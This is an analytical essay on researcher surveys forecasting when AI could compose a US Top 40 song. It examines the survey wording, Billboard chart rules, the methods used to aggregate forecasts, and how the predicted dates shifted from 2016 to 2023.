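# Forecasts that AI would write a Top 40 song, compared with what happened

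## The survey question and what would count as meeting it

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers when AI systems would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Taken together, those who were assigned the song question gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do it within a little over eleven years. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

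The 2016 forecast was for about 2027. Software can already turn a typed sentence into a sung recording. Whether this beats the forecast or still falls short of it depends on what the researchers thought they were predicting, and the question is less precise than it seems.

### The wording

The survey item, called the Top 40 milestone here, reads: "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40 ..." Respondents got no other guidance on what counts as a hit. The same two sentences appear in the 2016 task list and in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reprints them for the 2023 survey. The forecast therefore didn't move between those years because of a change in the question's wording.

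The survey also included an artist-imitation milestone: "Produce a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as "a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". This milestone is easier to score because it specifies the judges (experienced listeners) and their task (telling the two songs apart), so an experimenter could easily run the test. The Top 40 item doesn't specify a judge, unless the American public counts as one.

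AI Impacts asked when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of "the best resourced labs" could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. It also told respondents, "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both groups used the same definition.

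This definition is generous because it can be met before the song, or the system that would write it, exists. A well-funded lab only has to be able to build the system within twelve months, even if it decides against doing so because music is a distraction or its lawyers object. Read strictly, the feasibility date can fall any number of years before the first working system, and longer still before the first hit.

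Respondents may not have read the song question strictly as one about feasibility. The same surveys asked when machines would be able to do every human job, with explicit instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption. The forecasts were more than sixty years later than those for a nearly equivalent question about tasks. The 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues gives as one possible explanation that some people pictured actual adoption despite the instructions. Nobody has checked whether the same thing happened with songs, but a researcher who reads "reach the US Top 40" could easily think of record labels and radio.

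### Which Top 40

The question doesn't name a chart, and "Top 40" has at least two meanings in American music. It can mean positions 1 to 40 of the Billboard Hot 100, the main weekly song chart, or it can mean a radio chart, such as the one compiled by Mediabase, a company that monitors stations. When the K-pop group FIFTY FIFTY reached No. 38 on the Mediabase chart in January 2026, My Kiss Radio's *FIFTY FIFTY Cracks North American Top 40 With Hip-Hop Track ‘Skittlez’* (2026) explained that it ranks songs by how often stations across North America play them. Station programmers choose what to play, so a fairly small number of professionals determine which songs reach a radio Top 40. The Hot 100 fits "the US Top 40" better because it covers only the United States and counts what the public plays and buys as well as what stations play.

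Billboard builds the Hot 100 from streams, sales and radio airplay. Its data supplier, Luminate, converts all of them to one currency, the single sale. The ratios in Luminate's *Equivalent weighting*, in force since the first week of 2026, amount to this formula:

$$\text{units} = S + \frac{P}{100} + \frac{A}{250} + \frac{G}{400} + \frac{R}{700}$$

Here S is the number of copies sold (downloads or physical singles), P the streams by paying subscribers, A the streams with advertising, G the "programmed" streams, where the service picks the track, and R the radio audience. Suppose a song sells 5,000 downloads in a week, draws a million subscriber streams and a million streams with advertising, and reaches a radio audience of seven million. It earns 5,000 + 10,000 + 4,000 + 10,000 = 29,000 units. Billboard then applies its eligibility rules and ranks the songs.

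What it takes to reach a given rank changes over time. Under the ratios that applied until the end of 2025, the same imaginary song would have earned about 24,400 units, though every other song's total would have been lower too. Billboard also changed its rules for removing songs. Since October 2025, according to Stephen Thompson of NPR in Michigan Public's *After months of the same songs on the Hot 100*, a song leaves the chart if it drops below No. 25 after 26 weeks, rather than 52, or below No. 5 after 78 weeks. Ten songs left in the first week, which made room for newer ones. YouTube, unhappy that Billboard gives less weight to streams with advertising, announced that it would withdraw its data after January 16, 2026. Its plays had counted toward the Hot 100 since 2013, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Billboard just made free streams worth more on its US charts*. A song with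 most of its audience on YouTube would have done better on the chart in 2025 than it would have without that data.

None of this is large enough to turn a hit into a flop, but a song that finishes at No. 38 one week can miss the Top 40 in another week with the same audience because a superstar has released an album.

Billboard publishes many other charts, including some that cover a single genre and some that rank songs by sales, streams or airplay alone, as The Washington Times notes in its summary of the system. Some do both, such as Country Digital Song Sales, which counts only downloads of country songs. These charts are much easier to do well on than the Hot 100, where one download is worth as much as 100 subscriber streams. If 3,000 people buy a song and hardly anyone else hears it, it earns 3,000 units on the Hot 100, the equivalent of 300,000 subscriber streams, and has to compete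 with songs that collect units from every source. On a chart of country downloads, it competes only with downloads of other country songs. Streaming now brings in 84% of US recorded music revenue, by YouTube's figure, so paid downloads are a small market in which a few organised or curious fans can have a large effect. A song may therefore be No. 1 on a Billboard chart and nowhere near the Hot 100.

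### What the system has to do itself

The question's two sentences require the system to compose a song, deliver it as finished audio, and make it good enough for the Top 40. The audio condition is the clearest. A program that writes a melody for a human band to record doesn't qualify, because the band made the recording. For the same reason, an AI-assisted record, which people mainly made with some help from AI tools, doesn't count. The record has to be AI-generated, meaning that the lead vocal or the main creative elements came from AI.

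Full-song generators such as Suno, Udio and Treblo produce complete recordings from a typed description. A user might ask for a "slow country song about selling the family farm, older male voice, pedal steel", and can supply lyrics or let the system write them. After a short wait, the service returns a finished mix with synthetic vocals and backing, and the user can regenerate all or part of it. Nobody has to play an instrument, sing or read music. The result is an ordinary audio file that the user can download and upload elsewhere.

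The output is in the right form, but it is much less clear how much a person may contribute. The item sets no limit on prompting, writing the lyrics, discarding bad takes or editing afterwards. AI Impacts did limit human help in other tasks. One task on its 2016 list was to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and all seven tasks it added in 2023 rule out further human input once the machine has its instructions. The omission from the song items could mean that human help is allowed, but it is more probably because the survey team wrote them in 2016, when few people pictured a user who rejects forty takes and keeps one, and later left them unchanged so that forecasts stayed comparable.

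Selection matters more than it may seem. Suppose a generator produces a song of Top 40 quality once in a thousand attempts. After 3,000 attempts the chance of at least one such song is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

and a patient user with good ears will probably find it. Has the system composed a Top 40 song? It made every note. But the person did the part of the job that tells a hit from a dud, which is a large part of what record companies pay people for. Human songwriters discard plenty of songs too, of course, though they do their own discarding. The item asks for "a song" and not for a steady supply, which favours counting the one success in three thousand. A stricter reader would want the system to pick its own winner.

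*Toward Better AI Milestones*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on why such tests go wrong, proposes a milestone for the similar case of a novel. It allows no significant human input, on the grounds that a human editor "muddies the waters". That rule is sensible for a new test, but it can't be applied retroactively to a survey question that respondents answered without it.

### Capability and chart

Most of the disagreement comes from the remaining condition, "good enough". Under the capability test, the milestone is met when a system can produce a song good enough to chart, whether or not one has charted. Under the chart test, it is met only when an AI-generated song has reached the top 40 of the Hot 100.

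A song could meet the capability test without meeting the chart test. Suppose a laboratory generates a song called "Ferry Weather" and plays it, unlabelled, to several thousand listeners among twenty songs from the current Top 40. They rank it sixth, and a panel of radio programmers would put it on the air the next day. But the laboratory has no interest in the music business and never releases the song, so it never charts.

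Suppose someone uses AI to make a song called "Toaster Heart" in a minute, and it sounds hastily made. A senator denounces it as the end of music, late-night hosts play its worst verse, and for a week people stream it to hear how bad it is or buy it to annoy the senator. It enters the Hot 100 at No. 36 and drops off the next week. The song would meet the milestone on the chart test, but it would not be evidence that AI had met it on the capability test.

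In the second case, the song was good enough to reach the Top 40 only in the trivial sense that it got there, which any song could do with enough publicity. The senator's fans and enemies responded to the fact that a machine had made it. The useful question is whether it would have charted with ordinary promotion and an audience that didn't know that. The Second Thoughts essay gives a real example from publishing. A program called Racter had a book published in 1984, and it is unlikely that anyone would have published it if a person had written it. The essay calls commercial success "a poor yardstick" for an AI novel for much the same reason.

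Nobody can look up the result of the capability test. Most excellent songs never chart, so "good enough to reach the Top 40" has to mean something like "as good as songs that do". That standard depends on which charting songs are used for comparison. A superstar's weakest album track may reach No. 35 on the singer's name alone, and it is much easier to match than an unknown artist's song that charted on merit. AI Impacts' own descriptions lean toward the more demanding standard. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues describes its milestones as AI reaching or passing the level of human professionals, and AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* summarises the two song items as being about "top quality music". The survey team wrote those descriptions for readers, though, and respondents answered the item without them.

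The capability test is the right one for scoring the forecasts because it matches the survey question. "Good enough to reach" describes the song, and under the definition of "feasible", respondents were to disregard whether any lab would choose to make one. The chart test also requires someone to release and promote the song, listeners to tolerate its origin, and chart compilers to admit it, which some outside the United States refuse to do. Respondents had no reason to consider these requirements. If no AI song has charted, that is therefore only weak evidence that AI lacks the capability.

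A chart entry is stronger evidence, unless it is another case like "Toaster Heart". It also has an advantage over the capability test, because thousands of people with no stake in the argument determine the result by playing and buying songs, and anyone can look it up. Blind listening experiments are the closest equivalent for the capability test, but someone has to choose the songs, the listeners and the pass mark.

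## The 2016 survey and its forecast for the song

### Who answered

The 2016 forecast for the Top 40 milestone comes from 38 people. Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each researcher was asked about four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random. If all 352 had answered all four, each task would have received about 44 answers. The Top 40 song received 38 and the artist-imitation milestone 41. Because the tasks were assigned at random, probably only about four people answered both.

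Respondents had little time to think about each task. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces the survey's welcome page, which estimated that all seven parts would take 12 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". The fifth part covered four tasks and asked for three numbers on each. If every part took the same time, a respondent had about 25 seconds per task.

People with strong views on a subject are more likely to fill in a survey about it, so Grace and colleagues kept this one short and left its subject out of the invitation. They also used public information to compare the respondents with 399 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't replied. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,740 against 4,530) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), differences that the paper describes as small.

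That check covers the whole sample, but the song forecast came from only 38 people, so chance could have affected it. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task 44 years sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. If the two groups differed by a similar amount about songs, a few more people from either group among the 38 would have moved the forecast by years. But they may not have differed. Their forecasts for truck driving, which both groups expected much sooner, were less than half a year apart. The paper doesn't break the song answers down by region.

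The respondents may also have been the wrong people to ask. They knew machine learning, but whether a song charts depends partly on music and the public, and the survey didn't ask what they knew about either. Grace and colleagues raise a more general doubt about expert forecasts, citing a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They reply that progress in many technical fields has been regular over long periods, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that an average of many forecasts usually beats a randomly chosen forecaster. The regular trends they cite within AI are in logic problems, game playing and computer vision. They cite none for music, so only the point about averaging supports the song forecast, and averaging helps less with 38 forecasters than with 352.

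### Two questions, two sets of answers

Half of the respondents got the fixed-years question, which gave years and asked for the chances, and the other half got the fixed-probabilities question, which gave chances and asked for the years. The paper's description of the method lists the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but the questionnaire and the published results both use 20 instead of 25. If the people asked about the song were split evenly between the two formats, each version had about 19 answers.

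AI Impacts published the median answers for both song items. The last two rows of the table come from the list of milestones in the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| | Top 40 milestone | Artist-imitation milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: chance within 10 years | 27.5% | 60% |
| Fixed years: chance within 20 years | 50% | 75% |
| Fixed years: chance within 50 years | 90% | 99% |
| Fixed probabilities: years to a 10% chance | 5 | 5 |
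| Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed probabilities: years to a 90% chance | 20 | 20 |
| Published 50% date, in years | 11.4 | 10.8 |
| Number of respondents | 38 | 41 |

In both formats, researchers give three points on the same curve, which shows the probability that the task will be feasible by each future year. Someone with a settled view would give the same curve either way. For the Top 40 song, researchers asked for dates gave a 50% chance within ten years, by 2026. Those asked for probabilities gave a little over 25% by 2026, and reached 50% only at twenty years, in 2036.

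AI Impacts has used both dates from these medians. It begins its music page by saying that most machine learning researchers expect machines to create top quality music by 2036, the later date. Further down, it says the same figures suggest that the milestones are "likely to be reached in ten years", which doesn't fit a 27.5% chance. In its list of highlights from the survey, it also used the ten-year date, asking whether the era of superstar musicians would end if machines could write pop hits in Taylor Swift's style within a decade.

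### From 38 answers to one date

The paper gives a figure of 11.4 years from the survey, or late 2027. Its column heading, "median (years)", is easy to misread as meaning the middle respondent's answer. AI Impacts explains in its notes on the paper that the number is the year when an averaged distribution reaches 50%. It need not match any respondent's answer or any of the raw medians.

Grace and colleagues got there in steps. They took each respondent's three numbers as three points on a curve, whichever format had produced them. Through these points they drew a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises, and levels off at 100%. Its formula is

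$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

where t is the number of years since the survey, Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1, and k and θ are two numbers that can be adjusted to fit the respondent. The shape k sets how sharply the curve rises, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. The best values are those that minimise the squared misses,

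$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(F(t_i)-p_i\bigr)^2$$

where each p is a probability that the respondent gave and each t the year that goes with it. The team then averaged everyone's curves. For every future year, they took the mean of the probabilities that the individual curves gave for that year. The result is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

Reproducing the 11.4 years would require the individual answers to the song question, but the method can be illustrated by treating the two sets of published medians as if they were two respondents' answers. The medians from the fixed-probabilities question are 10% at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20. The best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of 3.71 and a scale of 3.02, and passes through 12%, 48% and 92% at those years. The medians from the fixed-years question are 27.5% at 10 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50.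 Their best-fitting curve has a shape of 1.42 and a scale of 17.4, and passes through 26%, 52% and 89%. Neither curve fits exactly, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and generally can't pass through three given points.

| Years after the survey | First curve (dates) | Second curve (probabilities) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 26% | 37% |
| 12.7 | 66% | 34% | 50% |
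| 20 | 92% | 52% | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 89% | 94% |

The averaged curve crosses 50% at about 12.7 years, early in 2029. This date only illustrates the method, and the published forecast is more than a year earlier. The two separate curves cross 50% at about 10.2 and 19.2 years, which have a midpoint of 14.7. The averaged curve crosses two years before that midpoint because the first curve is much steeper. By year 12.7 the first curve has reached 66% and the second 34%, which average to 50%. The aggregate date therefore falls closer to the forecast of a group that is fairly sure something will happen soon than to that of an equally large group that expects it later and is less sure when.

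The averaged curve is also very wide. It reaches 25% at a little under 8 years and 75% at about 22 years, so half of its probability lies between 2024 and 2038. A single year is a poor summary of such a wide curve, even if 2027 is the best one to quote.

The published date differs from the one in the example because the example uses only medians, while the real calculation uses everyone's answers. Suppose nineteen people answer the fixed-years question, and nine of them put the chance within ten years below 27.5% while nine put it above. The median is the same whether the lower nine all said 25% or all said 0%, and whether the upper nine all said 30% or all said 95%, but the mean changes. Two groups with identical medians can therefore give quite different aggregate forecasts. The same shortcut applied to the artist-imitation medians gives about 9.3 years, against the published 10.8. The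 shortcut is thus more than a year too late for the Top 40 song and a year and a half too early for the artist imitation. It puts the two forecasts over three years apart, while the published figures are about seven months apart, a negligible difference with samples this small.

The table does not show how much the 11.4-year estimate might have changed with another 38 researchers. The paper draws ranges around its milestones, but Grace and colleagues warn that these represent the respondents' own uncertainty, not the uncertainty of the estimate.

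### Other ways to average

The choice of method matters a good deal more than the formula suggests. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a follow-up survey run in 2019 and reanalysed the 2016 answers for comparison. Two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had been on the original team. The paper kept the gamma curves but combined them by taking the median of all the shapes and, separately, the median of all the scales, then drawing one curve from the pair. It cited evidence that this method is more accurate and noted that outliers affect the result less.

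Zhang and colleagues applied a new method to the same 2016 answers, which moved some forecasts by a few years and others by a decade. The date by which AI had a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2049 under the original method to 2059. The date for winning the World Series of Poker moved from early 2020 to the middle of 2021, and the date for outperforming professional testers at every Atari game moved from early 2025 to late 2033.

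The two curves in the worked example may show why this can happen. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the new method gives a shape of about 2.6 and a scale of about 10.2. That curve reaches 50% after roughly 23 years, later than either of the original curves. Early, confident forecasts tend to have a large shape and a small scale, and late, vague ones the reverse. Taking the midpoint of each separately can combine a fairly large shape with a fairly large scale, which matches nobody's forecast. The effect would be different with 38 curves, and may well be smaller, so 23 years shouldn't be taken as the second method's date for the song. The example is still a reason to prefer the simpler averaging for this question, even if the other method does better elsewhere.

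Adamczewski (2024) examined the same choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, using AI Impacts' 2023 data on when machines could do all human tasks and jobs. He criticised the gamma fit because it can discard part of a respondent's answer. In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is small because 0.90 and 0.9998 differ by only about 0.1, but the curve cut the chance of it not happening by then from 10% to 0.02%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that go through all three points, and found that the aggregate barely changed.

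Replacing the mean of the curves with their median, however, changed the result a lot. The median gave later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones, so the group looked more certain than it did with the mean. Adamczewski preferred the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. I think his caution is fair, because several methods are defensible and their results differ by more than a reader would expect from a figure as precise as "11.4 years".

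### How firmly the researchers held these views

The gap between 10 years and 20 is the clearest sign that respondents held their forecasts loosely. Grace and colleagues found a format effect in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had documented the same effect but hadn't clearly established which format produces more accurate answers, so they averaged the two. Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019, for the question about human-level machines. Their regression implies that people who had to name dates gave ones about 43% earlier. (The paper's text gives 57%, but that treats a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage.) They left the cause to future research. People asked for a date may readily answer "ten years", while people asked how likely AI is to do something no system can yet do may readily give a low percentage.

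The Top 40 song is one of the tasks for which the question format made the most difference. In the medians that AI Impacts published for all 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities question put a 50% chance at exactly ten years for 15 of them. If the formats agreed, the fixed-years group would have given each of those 15 about a 50% chance within ten years. It gave eight of them 50% or more and the other seven 40% or less. The song's 27.5% was the third lowest, above only inferring the physical laws of a virtual world (20%) and playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes' practice (25%). The artist-imitation milestone, also a song task, was the second highest at 60%.

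The difference between the forecasts for the two songs may not reflect a considered view about music, because different people answered the two questions and almost nobody compared the tasks. With about twenty people in each group, a few unusual opinions could produce much of the difference. A lab whose song experienced listeners can't tell from a new Taylor Swift song has presumably also made a song good enough for the Top 40, which suggests that imitation shouldn't come first. But a respondent could reasonably expect imitation sooner, since some of a superstar's songs chart because of her name, and a system might copy her voice and manner well enough to fool listeners without being able to write a hit for an unknown singer.

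The round numbers point the same way. Six of the 32 tasks have exactly the same medians under the fixed-probabilities question, 5, 10 and 20 years. Besides the two songs, they are:

- transcribing accented speech in a noisy room
- turning a short video into a realistic view of the scene from another angle
- beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot
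- working out the laws of a virtual world

Another seven tasks have forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 years. A pop song and a robot runner are unlikely to have the same prospects at all three levels of probability. Many respondents probably chose "about ten years" for tasks that seemed neither imminent nor remote, then added a round number on either side.

The answers are still informative, because the researchers separated tasks they thought easy from those they thought very hard. In the same format, they gave AI an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker within 3 years, writing a bestselling novel or short story within 30 and producing publishable mathematical theorems within 50. In the paper's final ranking, 22 of the 32 tasks come before the Top 40 song. But the researchers don't seem to have had an opinion about songs specific enough to distinguish 2026 from 2029, or perhaps from 2036.

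Researchers who named dates gave a 10% chance that the milestone would be feasible by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036. Those who named probabilities gave it about a 50% chance by 2036.

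## How the forecast moved in later surveys

In 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, asked a new group of researchers when an AI song would reach the Top 40. Zhang's team reported that this group was more optimistic than the one surveyed in 2016, giving a 50% chance by early 2031 rather than late 2038. But Grace's team had published a date of late 2027 from the same 2016 answers. The 2019 forecast is therefore earlier than one 2016 date and later than the other. It is also about as far from its survey as Grace's date was, at roughly 11 years.

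### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS), the same two conferences as in 2016. They collected most of the answers in September and October 2019 and the rest the following March, because a technical fault had dropped some questions from the first version. Of the 524 people who replied, 296 gave usable forecasts. Each person forecast three of 22 milestones. The milestones received about 36 answers on average, but the Top 40 song received 25, the fewest. The survey didn't include the artist-imitation milestone.

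Zhang and colleagues wanted milestones that anyone could later check, so they changed the song question in two ways. In 2016 the song had to be "good enough to reach" the Top 40, and in 2019 it had to be one that "reaches the US Top 40". They also asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas AI Impacts had asked when it would be feasible. Together, the changes meant that an AI-written song had to chart, rather than just be good enough to chart.

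An AI song can't chart before it is possible to make one, so the 2019 wording should push the forecast later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if the 2019 date for achieving a milestone is earlier than the 2016 date for when it would be feasible, "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed". That would be right if the same people had answered both times and each had a settled view. But 38 people answered one survey and 25 different people answered the other, so the beliefs of researchers in general may not have changed.

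Still, the typical answers look more optimistic. Fourteen of the 25 respondents got the fixed-probabilities question, and their median answers were 2 years to a 10% chance, 5.5 years to a 50% chance and 12.5 years to a 90% chance, compared with 5, 10 and 20 years in 2016. The other eleven got a fixed-years question that asked about 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. The median probability at 10 years, the only horizon in both versions of the fixed-years question, rose from 27.5% to 60%.

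The averages moved much less. The mean chance of a Top 40 song within ten years rose from 42% to 51%, though the second ten-year period ends three years later. Among those who named dates, the mean wait for a 50% chance grew from 15.8 years to 18.6, partly because someone in 2019 answered 100. Some researchers in the 2019 sample expected a hit very soon, but a quarter of those who named dates put a 50% chance at 20 years or more, as in 2016.

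### Comparing 2016 with 2019

Zhang and colleagues combined these answers by averaging everyone's curves, as Grace's team had done, and also by their own method of taking median shapes and scales. Their main results use the median method, and their supplementary tables give results from both.

Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the 50% date for the song moved from late 2038 to early 2031 with the median method, nearly eight years earlier. With averaged curves, it barely moved, from 2027.9 to 2028.0. The headline figures from the two papers can't be compared directly because they use different methods. Grace's team used averaged curves for 2016 and Zhang's main result for 2019 used the median method, so it is a coincidence that both put the song 11.4 years after the survey.

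The choice of method affects the rest of the survey as well. Zhang and colleagues write that 13 of the 18 milestones that appear in both surveys moved earlier. If one counts from their own table of averaged curves instead, only seven did, and eleven moved later. (The song is one of the eleven, by a tenth of a year.)

I think the averaged curves are the better guide for the song. In the 2016 survey, the medians of the two question formats put the 50% date in 2026 and 2036. A combined date ought to fall between them, but the median method gives 2038.9. The same problem appears in the 2019 survey, where the medians of the two groups put the 50% date in 2025 and shortly before late 2029, but the median method gives 2031.2. The averaged curves give 2028.0 for 2019. So most of the eight-year move to an earlier date comes from the median method's very late date for 2016, which few of the 38 respondents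 would have recognised as their view.

The new horizons in the fixed-years question may also have contributed. In 2016 respondents estimated the chance of the song within 50 years, and their median answer of 90% forces the fitted curve to rise slowly. The 2019 respondents gave no estimates beyond ten years. The gamma curve that fits their medians (1%, 15% and 60%) reaches about 97% at twenty years, while the one that fits the 2016 medians reaches 52%. The 2019 respondents may have been that confident about 2039, but they weren't asked.

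Even on the method that shows a large shift, chance could easily have produced the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran a randomisation test for each milestone, shuffling the answers between the two surveys many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. For the song, the largest vertical gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves is 31 percentage points, and shuffled groups differed by at least that much 59% of the time. A second test, based on the whole area between the curves, also gave 59%.

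The evidence that researchers revised their forecast is far stronger for a New York Times bestseller than for a Top 40 song. The 50% date for the bestseller came 25 years nearer with the median method and 15 years nearer with averaged curves. The random test gave 5.5% for the area between the curves, much closer to the usual threshold than the result for the song. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. Researchers in 2019 had already seen software write passable paragraphs.

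### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts returned to the original wording for its later surveys, so GovAI's is the only survey compared here that asked about a song that actually charts. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and ran from 12 June to 3 August. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the organisation has kept up to date, gives the 2022 survey's response rate as 17%. With 738 respondents, that means about 4,300 invitations. If each respondent had answered four of the 32 tasks, as in 2016, the song question would have received about 92 answers, and it probably received somewhat fewer.

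The 2023 survey, reported in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), was much larger. The team collected the names of authors at six publication venues instead of two, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and tested a $50 reward on a pilot group. People in the paid group were much more likely to reply, so the team offered the money to everyone. In all, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The survey added seven tasks to the original 32, and each task received about 250 estimates, more than six times as many as the song got in 2016 and ten times as many as in 2019.

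The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues plots the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for the Top 40 song on a chart but doesn't print the years. It does list the six tasks whose 50% dates were more than ten years away in 2023. Neither the Top 40 song nor the artist-imitation song is among them, so the forecast for the Top 40 song fell before late 2033. The abstract names the artist-imitation song as one of several milestones with at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028.

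Grace and colleagues also compare forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. The shifts had a standard deviation of 2.0 years, so the standard error of the average is about 0.35 years if each task counts as one observation. The paper gives 0.18 years, but the average shift is clearly different from zero with either figure.

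Both song tasks were among the 21 of 32 tasks whose forecast dates moved earlier. A chart in the 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues ranks the tasks by how far their dates moved, with the biggest advance first. The Top 40 song is ninth or tenth, and the artist imitation is sixteenth or seventeenth.

The preprint's appendix gives a rough estimate of the change, based only on the people who named dates. It compares their average answers for when the chance would reach 50%, after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. The wait for a Top 40 song was 2.6 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with an uncertainty range from 1.2 years longer to 6.5 years shorter. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The wait for the artist imitation was 2.4 years shorter, and the corresponding chance was about 10%. These waits appear to be counted from each survey,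 and the surveys were about a year and a quarter apart. If so, the forecast date for the Top 40 song moved roughly a year and four months earlier, close to the average for all tasks.

The same test found a clear change for only seven of the 32 tasks, and neither song task was among them. The clearest change was again for writing a bestselling novel, where the expected wait fell by six years.

### The dates side by side

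AI Impacts ran its fourth survey, with 1,580 respondents, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. If the survey kept the 2023 design, roughly 150 of them will have answered the song item. The table has no forecast date for this survey because AI Impacts' list of timeline surveys stops at 2023 and none of the papers compared here covers the 2024 answers. The papers on the 2019 survey and the 2016 reanalysis give forecasts as calendar years, so each wait is the forecast year minus the date when the typical respondent answered.

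| Survey and method | Answers on the song | What respondents had to date | Years to a 50% chance | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged curves | 38 | song feasible | 11.4 | late 2027 |
| 2016, median method | 38 | song feasible | 22.5 | late 2038 |
| 2019, averaged curves | 25 | song on the chart | 8.2 | start of 2028 |
| 2019, median method | 25 | song on the chart | 11.4 | early 2031 |
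| 2022, averaged curves | about 90 at most | song feasible | not printed | later than the 2023 date |
| 2023, averaged curves | about 250 | song feasible | under 10 | before late 2033 |
| 2024 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

There are only two usable forecasts for the artist-imitation milestone. The 2016 forecast was 10.8 years (2027), and the 2023 forecast was about five years or less (2028 or sooner).

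### A change of mind or a change of survey

Several things besides opinion changed between the waves, and some of them can be ruled out for the song.

A change in the mix of question formats could shift the forecast between surveys. People asked for dates give earlier forecasts than people asked for probabilities, so a survey with more of the first group would look more optimistic. For the song question, 20 people were asked for dates and 18 for probabilities in 2016, compared with 14 and 11 in 2019. The share asked for dates was 53% in 2016 and 56% in 2019, a difference too small to matter. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned the formats at random in equal numbers.

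Data cleaning can also move a forecast. In 2023 some respondents who should have typed a number of years typed a calendar year, such as 2033, which the team had to convert. Unconverted, that answer would put the song about two thousand years away. The team also replaced answers like "never" with 100 million years and discarded probabilities that fell over time. When Grace and colleagues improved their code and cleaning, the 2022 forecast for machines that outdo people at every task shifted by a year, from 2059 to 2060. The average change for tasks between 2022 and 2023 was no larger, although a year matters less in a forecast almost forty years out. For the song, the answers from the first two waves look clean. The longest wait anyone gave was 100 years in 2016 and 500 years in 2019, so stray calendar years cannot have distorted the comparison between those waves.

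The difference between the samples is harder to dismiss. About a quarter of the 2016 respondents had been undergraduates in Asia, judging by the background data Zhang and colleagues used when they recontacted them, compared with 39% of the 2019 sample. In both surveys, this group expected human-level machines much sooner than people who had studied in North America. If the same was true of songs, the change in respondents alone would have made the 2019 date earlier, so it is a little more notable that the averaged date didn't move.

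The 2023 survey sampled a wider part of the field than the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with the full sample and found very similar opinions on the questions they checked, but they don't report a check for the songs. The order of the questions also changed slightly, according to AI Impacts. I doubt that either difference explains much of the shift between 2022 and 2023, because the task forecasts moved earlier on average and the forecast for human-level machines moved much further in the same direction, by 13 years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had recently been released, so I would expect researchers to have changed their minds about something. It is less clear that they changed their minds about pop songs in particular, since the song forecast moved about as much as the average task forecast and its shift could easily be chance.

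Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016, and matched 49 of the replies to the same person's earlier answers. Five of these people had made forecasts about the Top 40 song. Four had estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and their median fell from 15 years to 12.5. Because a little over three years had passed, their median date still moved from about 2031 to 2032. The fifth had given a 20% chance by 2026, and now gave 10% by 2029.

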